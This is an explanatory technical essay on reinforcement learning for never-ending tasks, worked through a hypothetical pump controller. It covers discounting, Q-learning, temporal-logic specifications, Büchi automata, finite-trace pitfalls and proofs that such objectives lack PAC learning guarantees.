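# Reinforcement learning for objectives that never end: specifying, training and judging controllers that must run forever

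## What changes when the task has no end

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a maze, a board game or a pumping station. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy. It learns by changing the policy to get more reward over time, which can require passing up a large reward now.

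The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. An agent that acts in an MDP forever produces an infinite sequence of states and actions, called a run. Any finite beginning of a run is a prefix. The agent usually doesn't know the probabilities at first and has to learn from the prefixes it sees.

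### Tasks that end and tasks that don't

An agent learning to solve a maze might receive a reward of −1 for every step until it finds the exit. Its return (the total reward over the attempt) is then minus the number of steps it took. The experimenter puts it back at the entrance and it tries again. Each finite attempt is called an episode, and putting the agent back is called a reset. After a hundred episodes the agent has a hundred complete returns, so two policies can be compared by their average returns. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that episodes provide independent samples of a fixed policy's return, and that most of the field's benchmarks are episodic.

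*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) defines a continuing task as one in which the interaction never breaks into episodes and every reward matters. Its examples include inventory management and content recommendation, where the designer cannot reset the environment. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) adds autonomous monitoring and industrial process control, and notes that much of reinforcement learning's success has come from episodic tasks.

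A continuing task never ends, though it may stay exactly the same forever. The term is easy to confuse with "continual" reinforcement learning, which *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses for an agent that meets a stream of changing tasks and has to learn new ones without forgetting the old.

### A pump with two modes

A simple hypothetical pump illustrates the difficulty. Its states are ready, resting and broken. When the pump is ready, the controller chooses between two modes.

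- Steady mode delivers one unit of water and then rests for a step, so it delivers on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. It never fails.
- Fast mode delivers one unit on every step, but after each step the pump breaks for good with probability 0.001.

A broken pump delivers nothing and stays broken. Each unit delivered gives a reward of 1. The requirement is to deliver forever and never break.

The two policies to compare are "always steady" and "always fast". Always steady meets the requirement with probability 1. A pump that always runs fast survives n steps with probability 0.999ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so always fast meets the requirement with probability 0. This number, the probability that a policy produces a run that meets the requirement, is the policy's satisfaction probability. Early deliveries give the opposite impression:

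| Steps | Units delivered, steady | Expected units delivered, fast | Chance the fast pump still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10.0 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 50 | 95.2 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 632.3 | 36.8% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 864.8 | 13.5% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000.0 | 0.005% |

Fast mode leads in expected deliveries from the second step until about step 1,590. An engineer who tried each mode for 1,000 steps and compared the deliveries would probably choose fast, and in more than a third of such trials would see no failure. A controller that keeps returning to fast mode, however rarely, breaks the pump with probability 1, but one that runs fast for exactly ten steps and then stays in steady mode forever succeeds with probability of about 0.99.

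A long task can be modelled as endless even though no real pump runs forever. *Problem Formulation*, a section of Steven LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms*, describes a robot that carries materials around a factory through a long work shift. It models the shift as infinitely many stages because the robot's strategy should not depend on the shift's length.

An infinite run is the right model for a system whose last step nobody can name in advance. If the pump's controller knew the date on which the owner would scrap the pump, and cared only about expected deliveries, its best policy would be to run steady until 694 steps remained and then switch to fast, because breaking a pump that is about to be scrapped loses few deliveries. That policy is sensible if the date is real, but if the date is only when somebody stopped the simulation, the controller has learned to wreck a working pump.

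### Updating before the outcome is in

In the maze, an agent could wait for each episode to finish, read off the return and adjust its policy. This is called a Monte Carlo method. An agent can't learn to prefer the pump's steady mode this way, because the pump's task never ends. In their talk *Reinforcement Learning with Guarantees That Hold for Ever*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022), who work in formal verification, point out that a learner can't wait an infinite time, assess whether it succeeded, and only then update.

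Even the quantity to be learned needs repair. The total reward of always steady is infinite, but so is that of a pump that delivers one unit every thousand steps, and a plain sum cannot tell them apart. The most common fix is a discount factor γ, a number below 1 by which each later reward is multiplied once more:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 instead of infinity. The main alternative to discounting is to maximise the average reward per step. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards.

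The discounted return has a convenient property: the return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Q-learning, one of the oldest and most widely used algorithms in the field, turns this into a learning rule. It keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it makes one change:

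Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The first two terms in the brackets form a target, which is the reward just received plus the agent's current estimate of the reward still to come. The rule moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards that target. Using an estimate in place of rewards not yet seen is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn after every step, whether or not the task ever ends.

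In the pump example, all estimates start at zero, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The first fast step earns a reward of 1 and leaves the pump ready, so Q(ready, fast) rises to 0.1. After a second fast step, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 1.099, and the estimate rises to about 0.2. It keeps rising with each fast step until the pump breaks. On that step, the next state has a value of zero, so the target falls to 1.

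A failure therefore affects the calculation through a single transition, which occurs on average once in a thousand fast steps. An agent has about a 61% chance of running the pump fast for 500 steps without a failure, and it would then have the same data as if the pump could not break.

Bootstrapping lets the agent learn without waiting for the run to end, but it provides no evidence about the part of the run that hasn't happened yet. Every update relies on a finite prefix and an assumption about the rest. Q-learning assumes that the state contains everything relevant to the future and that the probabilities stay fixed. The proof that its estimates converge to the right values also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, without limit. The pump violates this last condition because the agent can never press "fast" again once the pump has broken, so it sees at most one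 failure in a single run.

Q-learning is not the only method that needs assumptions. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) studies about the simplest objective of this family, reaching a target state at some point. Earlier work had shown that when the transition probabilities are completely unknown, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy with high probability after a bounded number of samples. Such a guarantee becomes possible if the learner knows, for example, the smallest non-zero transition probability. For the pump, this means telling the learner in advance that anything that can happen on a step has a probability of at least one in a thousand. That is a lot to know about a machine, and the knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the test run.

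*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018), published four years before the talk by the same six researchers, partly answers the talk's question. It takes requirements on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check and reduces them to the problem of reaching a target, which off-the-shelf learning algorithms can handle. This removes the waiting from the learning problem but not the dependence on assumptions.

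### What resets were quietly providing

If the pump can break only once per run, the tempting solution is to train the agent on many pumps, or on one simulated pump that is restored after each failure. Most researchers do something similar. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) notes that simulated control tasks are conventionally episodic. According to Bowling and Elelimy, experimenters often split even naturally continuing environments into episodes during training.

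But a reset does more than allow a second attempt. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that it can automatically refill a resource, undo a change to the environment, or rescue the agent from a bad situation. Each of these cuts the link between an earlier action and its later consequences. Resetting the pump also repairs it, which gives the learner less reason to avoid damaging it.

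Wan and colleagues measured how much current algorithms depend on resets. They removed all resets from five simulated robot tasks and trained four well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms on each, with ten runs of 3 million steps per algorithm. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks replace the table of Q estimates or represent the policy. On three of the five tasks, all four algorithms failed to learn a reasonable policy in most runs. The researchers then built otherwise identical variants in which the robot jumped back to a starting position at random, with a probability between 0.0001 and 0.01 per step. Overall, the policies learned in these variants were significantly better.

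Resets helped in these experiments for two reasons. In a task where a humanoid robot has to stand up, one algorithm got stuck in a small region of poor states and explored too little to escape, and a random reset got it out. In the Swimmer task, where a jointed robot wriggles forward, the recorded angle of the front segment has no bounds, and in one run it drifted from 0 to −50 radians within the first million steps. The agent kept meeting values it had never seen, although the physical poses were repeating. Wrapping the angle into a single turn left the physics unchanged and improved three of the four algorithms by between 347% and 1,608%. These percentages are so large mostly because the algorithms had learned little before the change, but it still seems right that resets had been keeping the agent in a small, familiar part of the state space.

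These tasks were also more forgiving than the pump's, because Wan and colleagues chose or altered them so that the robot could always recover. Without that property, which the pump lacks, no algorithm can guarantee the quality of what it learns.

### The choices a designer faces

The designer of a controller for such a pump has to make a series of decisions, and the early ones constrain the later ones. The first is what exactly to require. "Deliver for ever" might or might not permit a pause of a thousand steps between units, and writing the requirement in a formal language such as temporal logic forces the designer to choose. Next, the designer has to decide which assumptions about the pump are defensible, given that no test run can settle whether they hold. If training happens in episodes, the agent must not treat the end of an episode as the end of the pump's working life.

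When a task has no end, the designer must choose whether to discount or average the rewards, and must translate the written requirement into rewards without changing which policy is best. If resets are unavailable, the agent must learn from one unbroken run. If the controller is a neural network, rewards must arrive often enough for it to learn from them. Some mistakes, such as breaking a pump, are permanent, so the designer must also limit what the agent may try while it is learning. Finally, the designer must decide whether to leave the trained controller running, based on tests that all ended after a finite number of steps.

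## Writing the objective down

The most common formal language for requirements like the pump's is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for specifying how programs should behave. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) attributes LTL's appeal in reinforcement learning to the difficulty of encoding the desired behaviour in a reward function by hand.

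### LTL, operator by operator

An LTL formula is built from propositions, statements that are true or false at each step. The pump example uses two, *deliver* (the pump delivers a unit on this step) and *broken*. A labelling function maps each step of a run to the set of propositions that hold there, which turns the run into an infinite sequence of labels. Always steady produces {deliver}, {}, {deliver}, {} and so on. A fast pump that breaks after its third step produces {deliver} three times and then {broken} forever.

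Formulas combine propositions with the usual connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and with operators that refer to time:

- X φ ("next") holds at a step if φ holds at the following step.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later step. It is short for "true U φ".
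- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later step. It is short for ¬F ¬φ.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the run's first step. The operators nest, and their order matters. G F deliver means that at every step there is a delivery now or later, so deliveries never stop. F G deliver means that from some step onwards the pump delivers on every step. Always steady satisfies the first formula and violates the second.

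The pump requirement is then

G ¬broken ∧ G F deliver

For this pump, the two halves of the objective, G ¬broken and G F deliver, are equivalent, because an unbroken pump always delivers again and a broken one never does. They would no longer be equivalent if the machine changed slightly. If the pump had an off switch, a controller could satisfy G ¬broken by leaving it off forever. With a weekly repair, the pump could break every week and still satisfy G F deliver.

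Other formulas capture other readings of "deliver forever". G deliver requires a unit on every step. The always steady policy fails it by resting, and the always fast policy fails it with probability 1 by breaking, so no policy has a positive probability of satisfying it. G (deliver ∨ X deliver) rules out two consecutive steps without a delivery, and always steady satisfies it. G F deliver allows pauses of any finite length.

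### From runs to policies

In this notation, a policy's satisfaction probability for a formula φ is

P(φ) = Pr( L(w) ⊨ φ )

where w is the random run that the policy produces, L(w) is its sequence of labels, and ⊨ means "satisfies". Some policies need memory. The one that runs fast for ten steps and then switches to steady mode, for example, has to count its steps. Yang and colleagues note that the best policy for an LTL objective may, in general, depend on the history and not only on the current state.

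The satisfaction probability doesn't reward a policy for making progress more often. In an example from Hahn and colleagues, a policy that is certain to make progress once every ten steps forever scores higher than one that would make progress on every step but has a 50% chance of failing altogether.

### A machine that checks infinite runs

A learning algorithm needs some way to track a formula while the run unfolds. A Büchi automaton does this. It has a finite set of states and reads one label per step, following a transition to its next state each time. Some transitions are marked as accepting, and the automaton accepts an infinite run if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. For the pump requirement two states are enough, *working* and *dead*:

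- From *working*, a label with deliver and without broken leads back to *working* along an accepting transition.
- From *working*, an empty label leads back to *working* along an ordinary transition.
- From *working*, any label with broken leads to *dead*, which has no way out and no accepting transitions.

Here is the automaton on a good run and a bad one:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 and after |
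|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always steady | accepting | ordinary | accepting | ordinary | accepting | alternates forever |
| Fast, breaks after step 3 | accepting | accepting | accepting | moves to *dead* | dead | dead forever |

After three steps, the bad run has taken three accepting transitions and the good run has taken two. The bad run never takes another, while the good run takes infinitely many.

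An ω-regular objective is any requirement that some Büchi automaton can check. Every LTL formula describes one, but some ω-regular objectives can't be written in LTL. For example, an automaton that alternates between two states can check "deliver on every odd-numbered step, whatever happens on the even ones", but no LTL formula that uses only the proposition "deliver" expresses it.

The pump's automaton is deterministic, meaning that each label allows exactly one transition from the current state. F G a is harder because no finite memory of the past can determine whether the last step without a is the current one or is still to come. Its automaton therefore has a choice at each step. It can wait, or it can jump to a state where any further step without a makes that sequence of choices fail. It accepts a run if at least one sequence of choices succeeds. The translation into rewards has to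 address which automata a learner can safely use.

### What a prefix can settle

Since nobody sees a whole run, it matters which formulas a finite prefix can decide. The classification in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) gives an almost direct answer. It sorts requirements by how many of a run's finite prefixes must pass a given test, such as "the prefix ends with a delivery".

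The table below adds the finitary class. Three of the table's examples come from Yang and colleagues and are standard reinforcement learning exercises: balancing a pole on a moving cart, rocking an underpowered car up a hill, and swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there.

| Class | Prefixes that must pass | Example | What a prefix can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | one of known length | valve open for two steps: open ∧ X open | everything, by a known step |
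| Safety | all | cart-pole: G up | can refute, never confirm |
| Guarantee | at least one | mountain car: F goal | can confirm, never refute |
| Recurrence | infinitely many | pump deliveries: G F deliver | neither |
| Persistence | all but finitely many | pendulum: F G up | neither |

*Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) explains that any run violating a safety formula has a finite "bad prefix", after which no continuation can satisfy the formula. If a pole must stay up forever, a fall proves a violation, but a million steps upright don't prove that it will stay up for the next one. The reverse holds for guarantee formulas, because they are the negations of safety formulas. A finite prefix can prove that a run satisfies a guarantee formula, but not that it violates one. Recurrence and persistence formulas are also negations of each other, but a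 finite prefix can't prove that a run satisfies or violates either kind. For example, if a pump must deliver water infinitely often, neither a dry year nor a delivery today shows whether it will.

The last column describes the formulas in the table, not every property in their classes. For example, a ∨ G b is a safety property, but a run that begins with a confirms it immediately. The classes also overlap, since recurrence and persistence each contain all the safety and guarantee properties. Two further classes consist of logical combinations: obligation (e.g. F a ∧ G b) and reactivity (e.g. G F a ∧ F G b), which is the most general class.

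The full pump requirement is a recurrence property. A run satisfies it exactly when infinitely many of the run's prefixes end with a delivery and contain no breakage. A single broken label is enough to show that a run violates the requirement, but we can't confirm from any finite prefix that a run satisfies it.

These verdicts depend only on the labels. An engineer who knows that this pump never recovers can treat a single broken label as a violation of G F deliver too, but that fact about the pump isn't in the formula.

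*Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, part of the documentation for the LTL and automata toolkit Spot, classifies 37 of the 55 specification patterns in a well-known catalogue as safety properties, 12 as recurrence properties and six as other classes. A finite prefix can therefore expose a violation of about two-thirds of the patterns. But a specification that contains only safety properties can omit essential requirements. Manna and Pnueli describe one that forbids two programs from using a shared resource at the same time but doesn't require that each eventually gets its turn, so a system in which neither program ever uses the resource satisfies it.

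### Liveness, and requirements that ignore the past

That specification lacked a liveness property. A requirement is a liveness property if every finite prefix can be extended to a run that satisfies the requirement. Manna and Pnueli recall a theorem that every requirement is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The pump formula already has this form, with G ¬broken as the safety property and G F deliver as the liveness property.

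Kazemi and colleagues need finer distinctions, because they want to learn from a single run in which the agent has already done all sorts of things. They use three definitions:

- A requirement is *absolute liveness* if some run satisfies it and adding any finite prefix to a good run leaves it good. For an LTL formula φ that some run satisfies, this amounts to saying that φ and F φ are equivalent.
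- It is *stable* if removing any finite prefix from a good run leaves it good.
- It is a *fairness* property if it is both.

| Formula | Liveness | Absolute liveness | Stable | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ∨ F b | yes | no | no | no |
| F a | yes | yes | no | no |
| G a ∨ G F b | yes | no | yes | no |
| G F a | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| G ¬broken | no | no | yes | no |
| G ¬broken ∧ G F deliver | no | no | yes | no |

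The first row shows why ordinary liveness is too weak for their purpose. A run that starts with a and never contains b satisfies the property, but adding one empty step to the front makes it fail. A run that satisfies F a still satisfies it after any steps are added to the front. F a isn't stable, though, because a run where a holds only on the first step no longer satisfies it once that step is removed.

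G ¬broken is not an absolute liveness property, because adding one broken step to the start of a perfect run violates it. The full pump requirement fails for the same reason, so Kazemi and colleagues' method for learning without resets, which covers only absolute liveness, does not apply to it. They point out that putting F in front of any satisfiable formula turns it into an absolute liveness property. For the pump, that gives F (G ¬broken ∧ G F deliver), which allows any number of breakdowns as long as they eventually stop. This changes nothing if nobody can repair the machine. If a crew can repair it, the new formula allows every breakdown during training, even though the repairs may be expensive.

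### Why not use a logic for finite runs?

LTLf uses the same syntax as LTL but interprets formulas over finite sequences, such as training runs and tests. In LTLf, F φ means that φ holds at some point before the sequence ends, and G φ means that φ holds at every step until it ends. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) shows that this changes the meaning of nested operators. No steps follow the last one, so F a holds there only if a does. G F a therefore holds exactly when a holds at the last step. F G a reduces to the same condition, so LTLf cannot distinguish recurrence (G F a) from persistence (F G a).

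Suppose the engineer trains the pump's controller in episodes of 1,000 steps and scores each with the pump requirement in LTLf. The always-steady policy delivers on odd-numbered steps and rests on step 1,000, so it fails every time. The always-fast policy passes if the pump is still working on step 1,000, which has probability 0.368. The best policy runs fast for one step, so that later deliveries fall on even-numbered steps, and then stays in steady mode. It passes with probability 0.999. If the episodes lasted 999 steps, the always-steady policy would pass every time, so its ranking against the always-fast policy depends on whether the episode length is odd or even.

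Some formulas are unaffected by the change. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) gives a test for this, which extends a finite sequence with an "end" marker that repeats forever while every other proposition is false, and checks whether the formula's truth value stays the same. Of 18 standard patterns for modelling business processes, 17 pass, which is reassuring for processes that finish. G a fails, though, and it is about the simplest requirement for a controller that runs forever.

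They also show that a patrol specification can become impossible to satisfy when runs are finite. Suppose a robot must visit room A, must go to B at some point after every visit to A and to A after every visit to B, and can't be in both at once. On an infinite run, it can alternate between the rooms. No finite run satisfies the formula, because the robot would still have to visit the other room after its last visit to either one. They criticise earlier work for building a Büchi automaton and then treating its accepting states as the final states of an ordinary finite automaton. The correct finite automaton for the patrol formula accepts no runs.

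A better way to reuse finite-run tools is to state which prefixes a formula applies to. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) does this by placing a quantifier in front of a finite-run formula: every prefix, some prefix, infinitely many prefixes, or all but finitely many. These quantifiers correspond to Manna and Pnueli's four classes, and the resulting logic can express exactly what LTL can. In LTLf, G F deliver only means "the sequence ends with a delivery", but requiring it of infinitely many prefixes restores its LTL meaning, that deliveries happen infinitely often.

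The logic makes computation easier because much of the work can use deterministic finite automata, which are far easier to construct than deterministic automata for infinite runs. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) applies the logic to MDPs, and *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) shows how to translate ordinary LTL formulas into it.

### How specifications go wrong

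A formula is unambiguous, but the person who wrote it may have meant something else. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied researchers and learners in four rounds over two years and found several misconceptions about what LTL formulas mean. Small mistakes can have large effects. If the engineer writes F G deliver instead of G F deliver, the pump must at some point start running fast and never slow down, and the best achievable satisfaction probability drops from 1 to 0.

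Even a formula that the engineer understands can allow behaviour nobody wants. If the pump again has an off switch, a controller can deliver only on steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and still satisfy the pump requirement with probability 1. It yields seven units in the first million steps, compared with 500,000 for the always-steady policy.

Maximizing reward as well as satisfying the formula doesn't necessarily help. Kazemi and colleagues give an example with the requirement G F a and two states, only one of them labelled a, where the agent earns 1 per step for staying in the other. A policy that stays away for k steps, visits a, and repeats with ever larger k satisfies the formula and still earns the maximum average reward of 1. With a fixed k the average is k/(k + 2), which is 0.01 short of the maximum even at k = 198, so maximizing reward here favors ever rarer visits to a.

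The engineer can instead limit the pause between deliveries, for instance by requiring at least one in any ten consecutive steps. The delivery half then becomes a safety property, so a finite prefix can show that it has been violated, though not that it will always hold. The engineer has to choose the limit, however, and one that is too tight makes the requirement impossible to meet, as it was with G deliver.

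Implications cause a different problem. Suppose we add the proposition *ready* and require that "whenever the pump is ready, it eventually delivers", or G (ready → F deliver). This formula holds on every possible run, because a broken pump is never ready again. Always fast therefore satisfies it with probability 1, even though it sounds like a sensible service requirement.

The same thing happens on a larger scale when engineers state what they assume about the environment. They commonly write the specification as assumptions → guarantees. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out that a controller fails this specification only if the assumptions hold and the guarantees don't, so it may succeed by forcing the environment to break the assumptions. For example, if the pump had to deliver forever provided that its power kept returning, a controller with access to the main breaker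 could meet the specification by switching the power off for good.

*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a two-robot case in which the specification assumes that certain doors will be open infinitely often. From some positions, the second robot can't avoid getting stuck. This violates the assumptions, so the first robot's controller wins without having to meet its guarantees.

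Everything so far has assumed that the labels are correct, but in a real plant *deliver* comes from a flow sensor, which can be wrong. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for reward machines, which are finite automata that give rewards according to the history so far. In its running example, a robot has to dig up gold and bring it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. It gives one pyrite cell a 60% chance of being gold. If it then labels the cell "gold", the automaton moves to the wrong state, and the error carries over into every later step.

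Li and colleagues show that keeping probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels can fail too. Suppose the robot digs in that cell five times and treats each dig as independent evidence. Its belief that it has found gold rises to 1 − 0.4⁵, about 99%, although all five digs share the same error. Li and colleagues therefore also consider a model that estimates the automaton's state directly from the whole history.

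Other researchers learn the reward machine from data. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) observe in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that most such methods assume perfect event detection and learn incorrect machines when there are detection errors. Their own method keeps a probability for each event and learns mainly from the less uncertain histories. In their experiments, it did about as well as methods with hand-written reward machines, despite the noise.

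Label errors do more damage in infinite runs than a finite test suggests. Suppose the flow sensor on a broken pump falsely reports a delivery with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step, independently. With probability 1 it will do so infinitely often, and the labelled run will satisfy G F deliver even though no water ever flows again. Similarly, a false breakage alarm with a chance of one in a million per step will eventually go off, and the labelled run will violate G ¬broken. With those labels, always steady and always fast both have a satisfaction probability of 0.

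## What finite experience cannot settle

Even with a perfect flow sensor and correct labels, a single prefix can't show that a run satisfies the pump requirement. A learner can collect thousands of prefixes, estimate how often each mode leads to a failure, and compute the best policy from those estimates, but it is hard to know how many samples are enough.

The usual standard is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The engineer picks a tolerance ε and a risk δ, say 0.1 each. An algorithm has the guarantee if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a policy after N samples whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best achievable. N may grow polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ, but it must not depend on the transition probabilities, since the learner doesn't know them.

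Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee across all environments if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a prefix of some known length always decides it. This excludes the pump requirement, G up for the cart-pole, and F goal for the mountain car, even though a finite prefix can refute G up and confirm F goal.

### Two worlds that look the same

The proof uses two small MDPs, each with a start, a goal and a trap. The objective is F goal, and the agent can't leave the goal or the trap. At the start it has two actions, a and b. In the first MDP, a leads to the goal with probability p, b leads to the trap with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays at the start. The second MDP swaps the two actions. In either MDP, an agent that always chooses the action that can lead to the goal reaches it with probability 1, however small p is.

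The argument has three steps:

1. No policy is good in both worlds. The agent leaves the start sooner or later, and the action it takes on that step decides where it goes. An action that leads to the goal in one world leads to the trap in the other, so a policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two worlds add up to 1. For any ε below 0.5, a policy can be within ε of the best in at most one of them.
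2. Until the learner sees an exit from the start, its data have the same distribution in both worlds. Whatever rule it uses to choose a policy from such data, its chance of choosing well is at most 1/2 in at least one world.
3. Each sample shows an exit with probability at most p, so N samples show none with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ.

In at least one world, then, the learner fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

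N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, the bound is about 15 samples at p = 0.1, 1,609 at p = 0.001 and 1.6 million at p = 0.000001. The bound can't be improved for these two worlds, because a learner that samples only the start, picks the right action once it has seen an exit, and otherwise tosses a coin fails with probability exactly ½(1 − p)ᴺ.

An engineer who knew p could choose a large enough N. But for any N fixed in advance, there is a p small enough to make it too few. Yang and colleagues show that the bound holds even when the learner can use a generative model, a simulator that can start from any state and try any action there.

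The same problem can arise with pumps. Suppose an engineer has one of two pump models that look identical. In the first, fast mode breaks the pump with probability 0.001 per use and steady mode never does. In the second, the reverse is true. The engineer tests each mode 1,000 times, replacing any pump that breaks with a new one of the same model. There is a 36.8% chance that no pump breaks, and in that case the data don't favour either mode.

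### From one goal to every undecided formula

To extend the bound beyond F goal, Yang and colleagues show that every formula that isn't finitary has a run they call "uncommittable". Such a run repeats some loop forever and satisfies the formula, but after any number of repetitions, some continuation violates it. A run is also uncommittable if the endless loop violates the formula but, after any number of repetitions, some continuation satisfies it. For the pump requirement, the loop is a step labelled {deliver}, and the continuation is {broken} forever.

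They find the loop in a deterministic automaton for the formula. If no accepting loop had a path to a rejecting one, any run that reached an accepting loop would be certain to satisfy the formula, and the formula would belong to the guarantee class. The same argument with accepting and rejecting swapped covers the safety class. A formula in both classes is finitary, so any formula that isn't finitary must have an uncommittable run of at least one kind.

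To complete the proof for the pump requirement, we label the start and the goal {deliver} and the trap {broken}. A run then satisfies the requirement exactly when it reaches the goal, so an algorithm that could guarantee a good policy for the pump requirement could also guarantee one for F goal.

For finitary formulas, the proof is constructive. An ordinary finite automaton tracks the formula and gives a reward of 1 when the run first satisfies it, and a known algorithm for fixed-length tasks learns from this reward. The number of samples is polynomial in the number of states, though the size of the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

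### Fifteen algorithms on the look-alike problem

Yang and colleagues also tested how 15 existing algorithms behave as p shrinks. Each algorithm combined one of five ways of turning LTL into rewards with one of three learning rules (Q-learning and two relatives). The first test used F goal and a look-alike MDP. They lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 in five steps and raised N from 10 to 100,000 in 21 steps. With ε = 0.1, they repeated each setting until they could precisely estimate the probability that the algorithm returned a near-optimal policy.

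For every p, this probability rose from 0 towards 1 as N grew, but smaller values of p required larger N. Yang and colleagues describe the number of samples needed for a 0.9 chance of success as growing exponentially. Since p fell by a constant factor at each step, growth in proportion to 1/p would also look exponential, and the lower bound grows at roughly that rate. A second test, in a gridworld with trap cells, gave similar results.

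The theorem doesn't depend on this experiment, and testing five values of p couldn't prove it, but the results illustrate what it means in practice. All the algorithms learned the task within the range tested, after Yang and colleagues had tuned them to do so. But an engineer who doesn't know p can't tell which of the five curves applies, or therefore when to stop.

### Why tiny probabilities matter so much

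In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result at the same time: no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for the whole class of safety specifications. Their proof constructs a specification on which any given algorithm fails, and they note that it can be adapted to reachability. Yang and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it covers each non-finitary formula separately, which gives the exact boundary between learnable and unlearnable formulas. The two papers also count samples differently. Alur and colleagues count the policies an algorithm outputs, over an endless run of learning, that are not near-optimal. This difference doesn't affect the core difficulty.

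They attribute the difficulty to LTL objectives not being robust. An objective is robust if the best policy for a sufficiently accurate estimate of the MDP is also nearly best for the real one. Discounted reward is robust, but a safety objective isn't, because changing a transition probability from zero to almost zero can change the probability of satisfying the objective from 1 to 0.

Average reward has the same problem. On a pump whose fast mode can't fail, always running fast earns a long-run average of 1 per step. If fast mode fails on average once in a million steps, that average is 0, because the pump eventually breaks and earns nothing afterwards. Always running steady earns 0.5 on both pumps. No policy comes within 0.2 of the best average on both, and no fixed number of samples can reliably tell every such pair apart. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the value of always running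 fast drops only from 100 to 99.99.

### No deadline is not the same as no learning

The theorem is consistent with agents eventually learning LTL objectives. In either of the look-alike worlds, a learner that can reset and keeps sampling the start will see an exit with probability 1, and from then on it can choose correctly. If p = 0.001, this takes 1,000 samples on average. Without knowing something about p, nobody can say in advance how many samples will be enough.

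An algorithm learns in the limit if it eventually succeeds, with no bound on how long that takes. Alur and colleagues left open whether one algorithm can do this for every LTL formula. They also note that existing algorithms often work well in practice, which suggests that realistic environments have structure that worst-case MDPs lack. That seems right, but someone must specify that structure before it can support a guarantee.

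For a real pump, "eventually" may also be expensive, because an engineer with only one pump can't afford even the first failure.

### Asking for less

An engineer can get a guarantee by replacing "forever" with a fixed number of steps H. Requiring the pump to keep working for the next 1,000 steps, for example, is a finitary requirement. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives a rate of SAH³/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, for problems small enough to list all S states and A actions in a table. Making H ten times larger therefore requires about a thousand times as many samples.

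The larger problem is that a short horizon hides the failures that matter in the long run. If fast mode fails once in a million steps, the always-fast policy survives 1,000 steps with probability 0.999, so an algorithm with ε = 0.1 may return it. The policy falls more than 0.1 short of the optimum only when H exceeds about 105,000, and raising H that far multiplies the sample bound by more than a million. To choose such an H, the engineer must already know roughly how rare the failures are.

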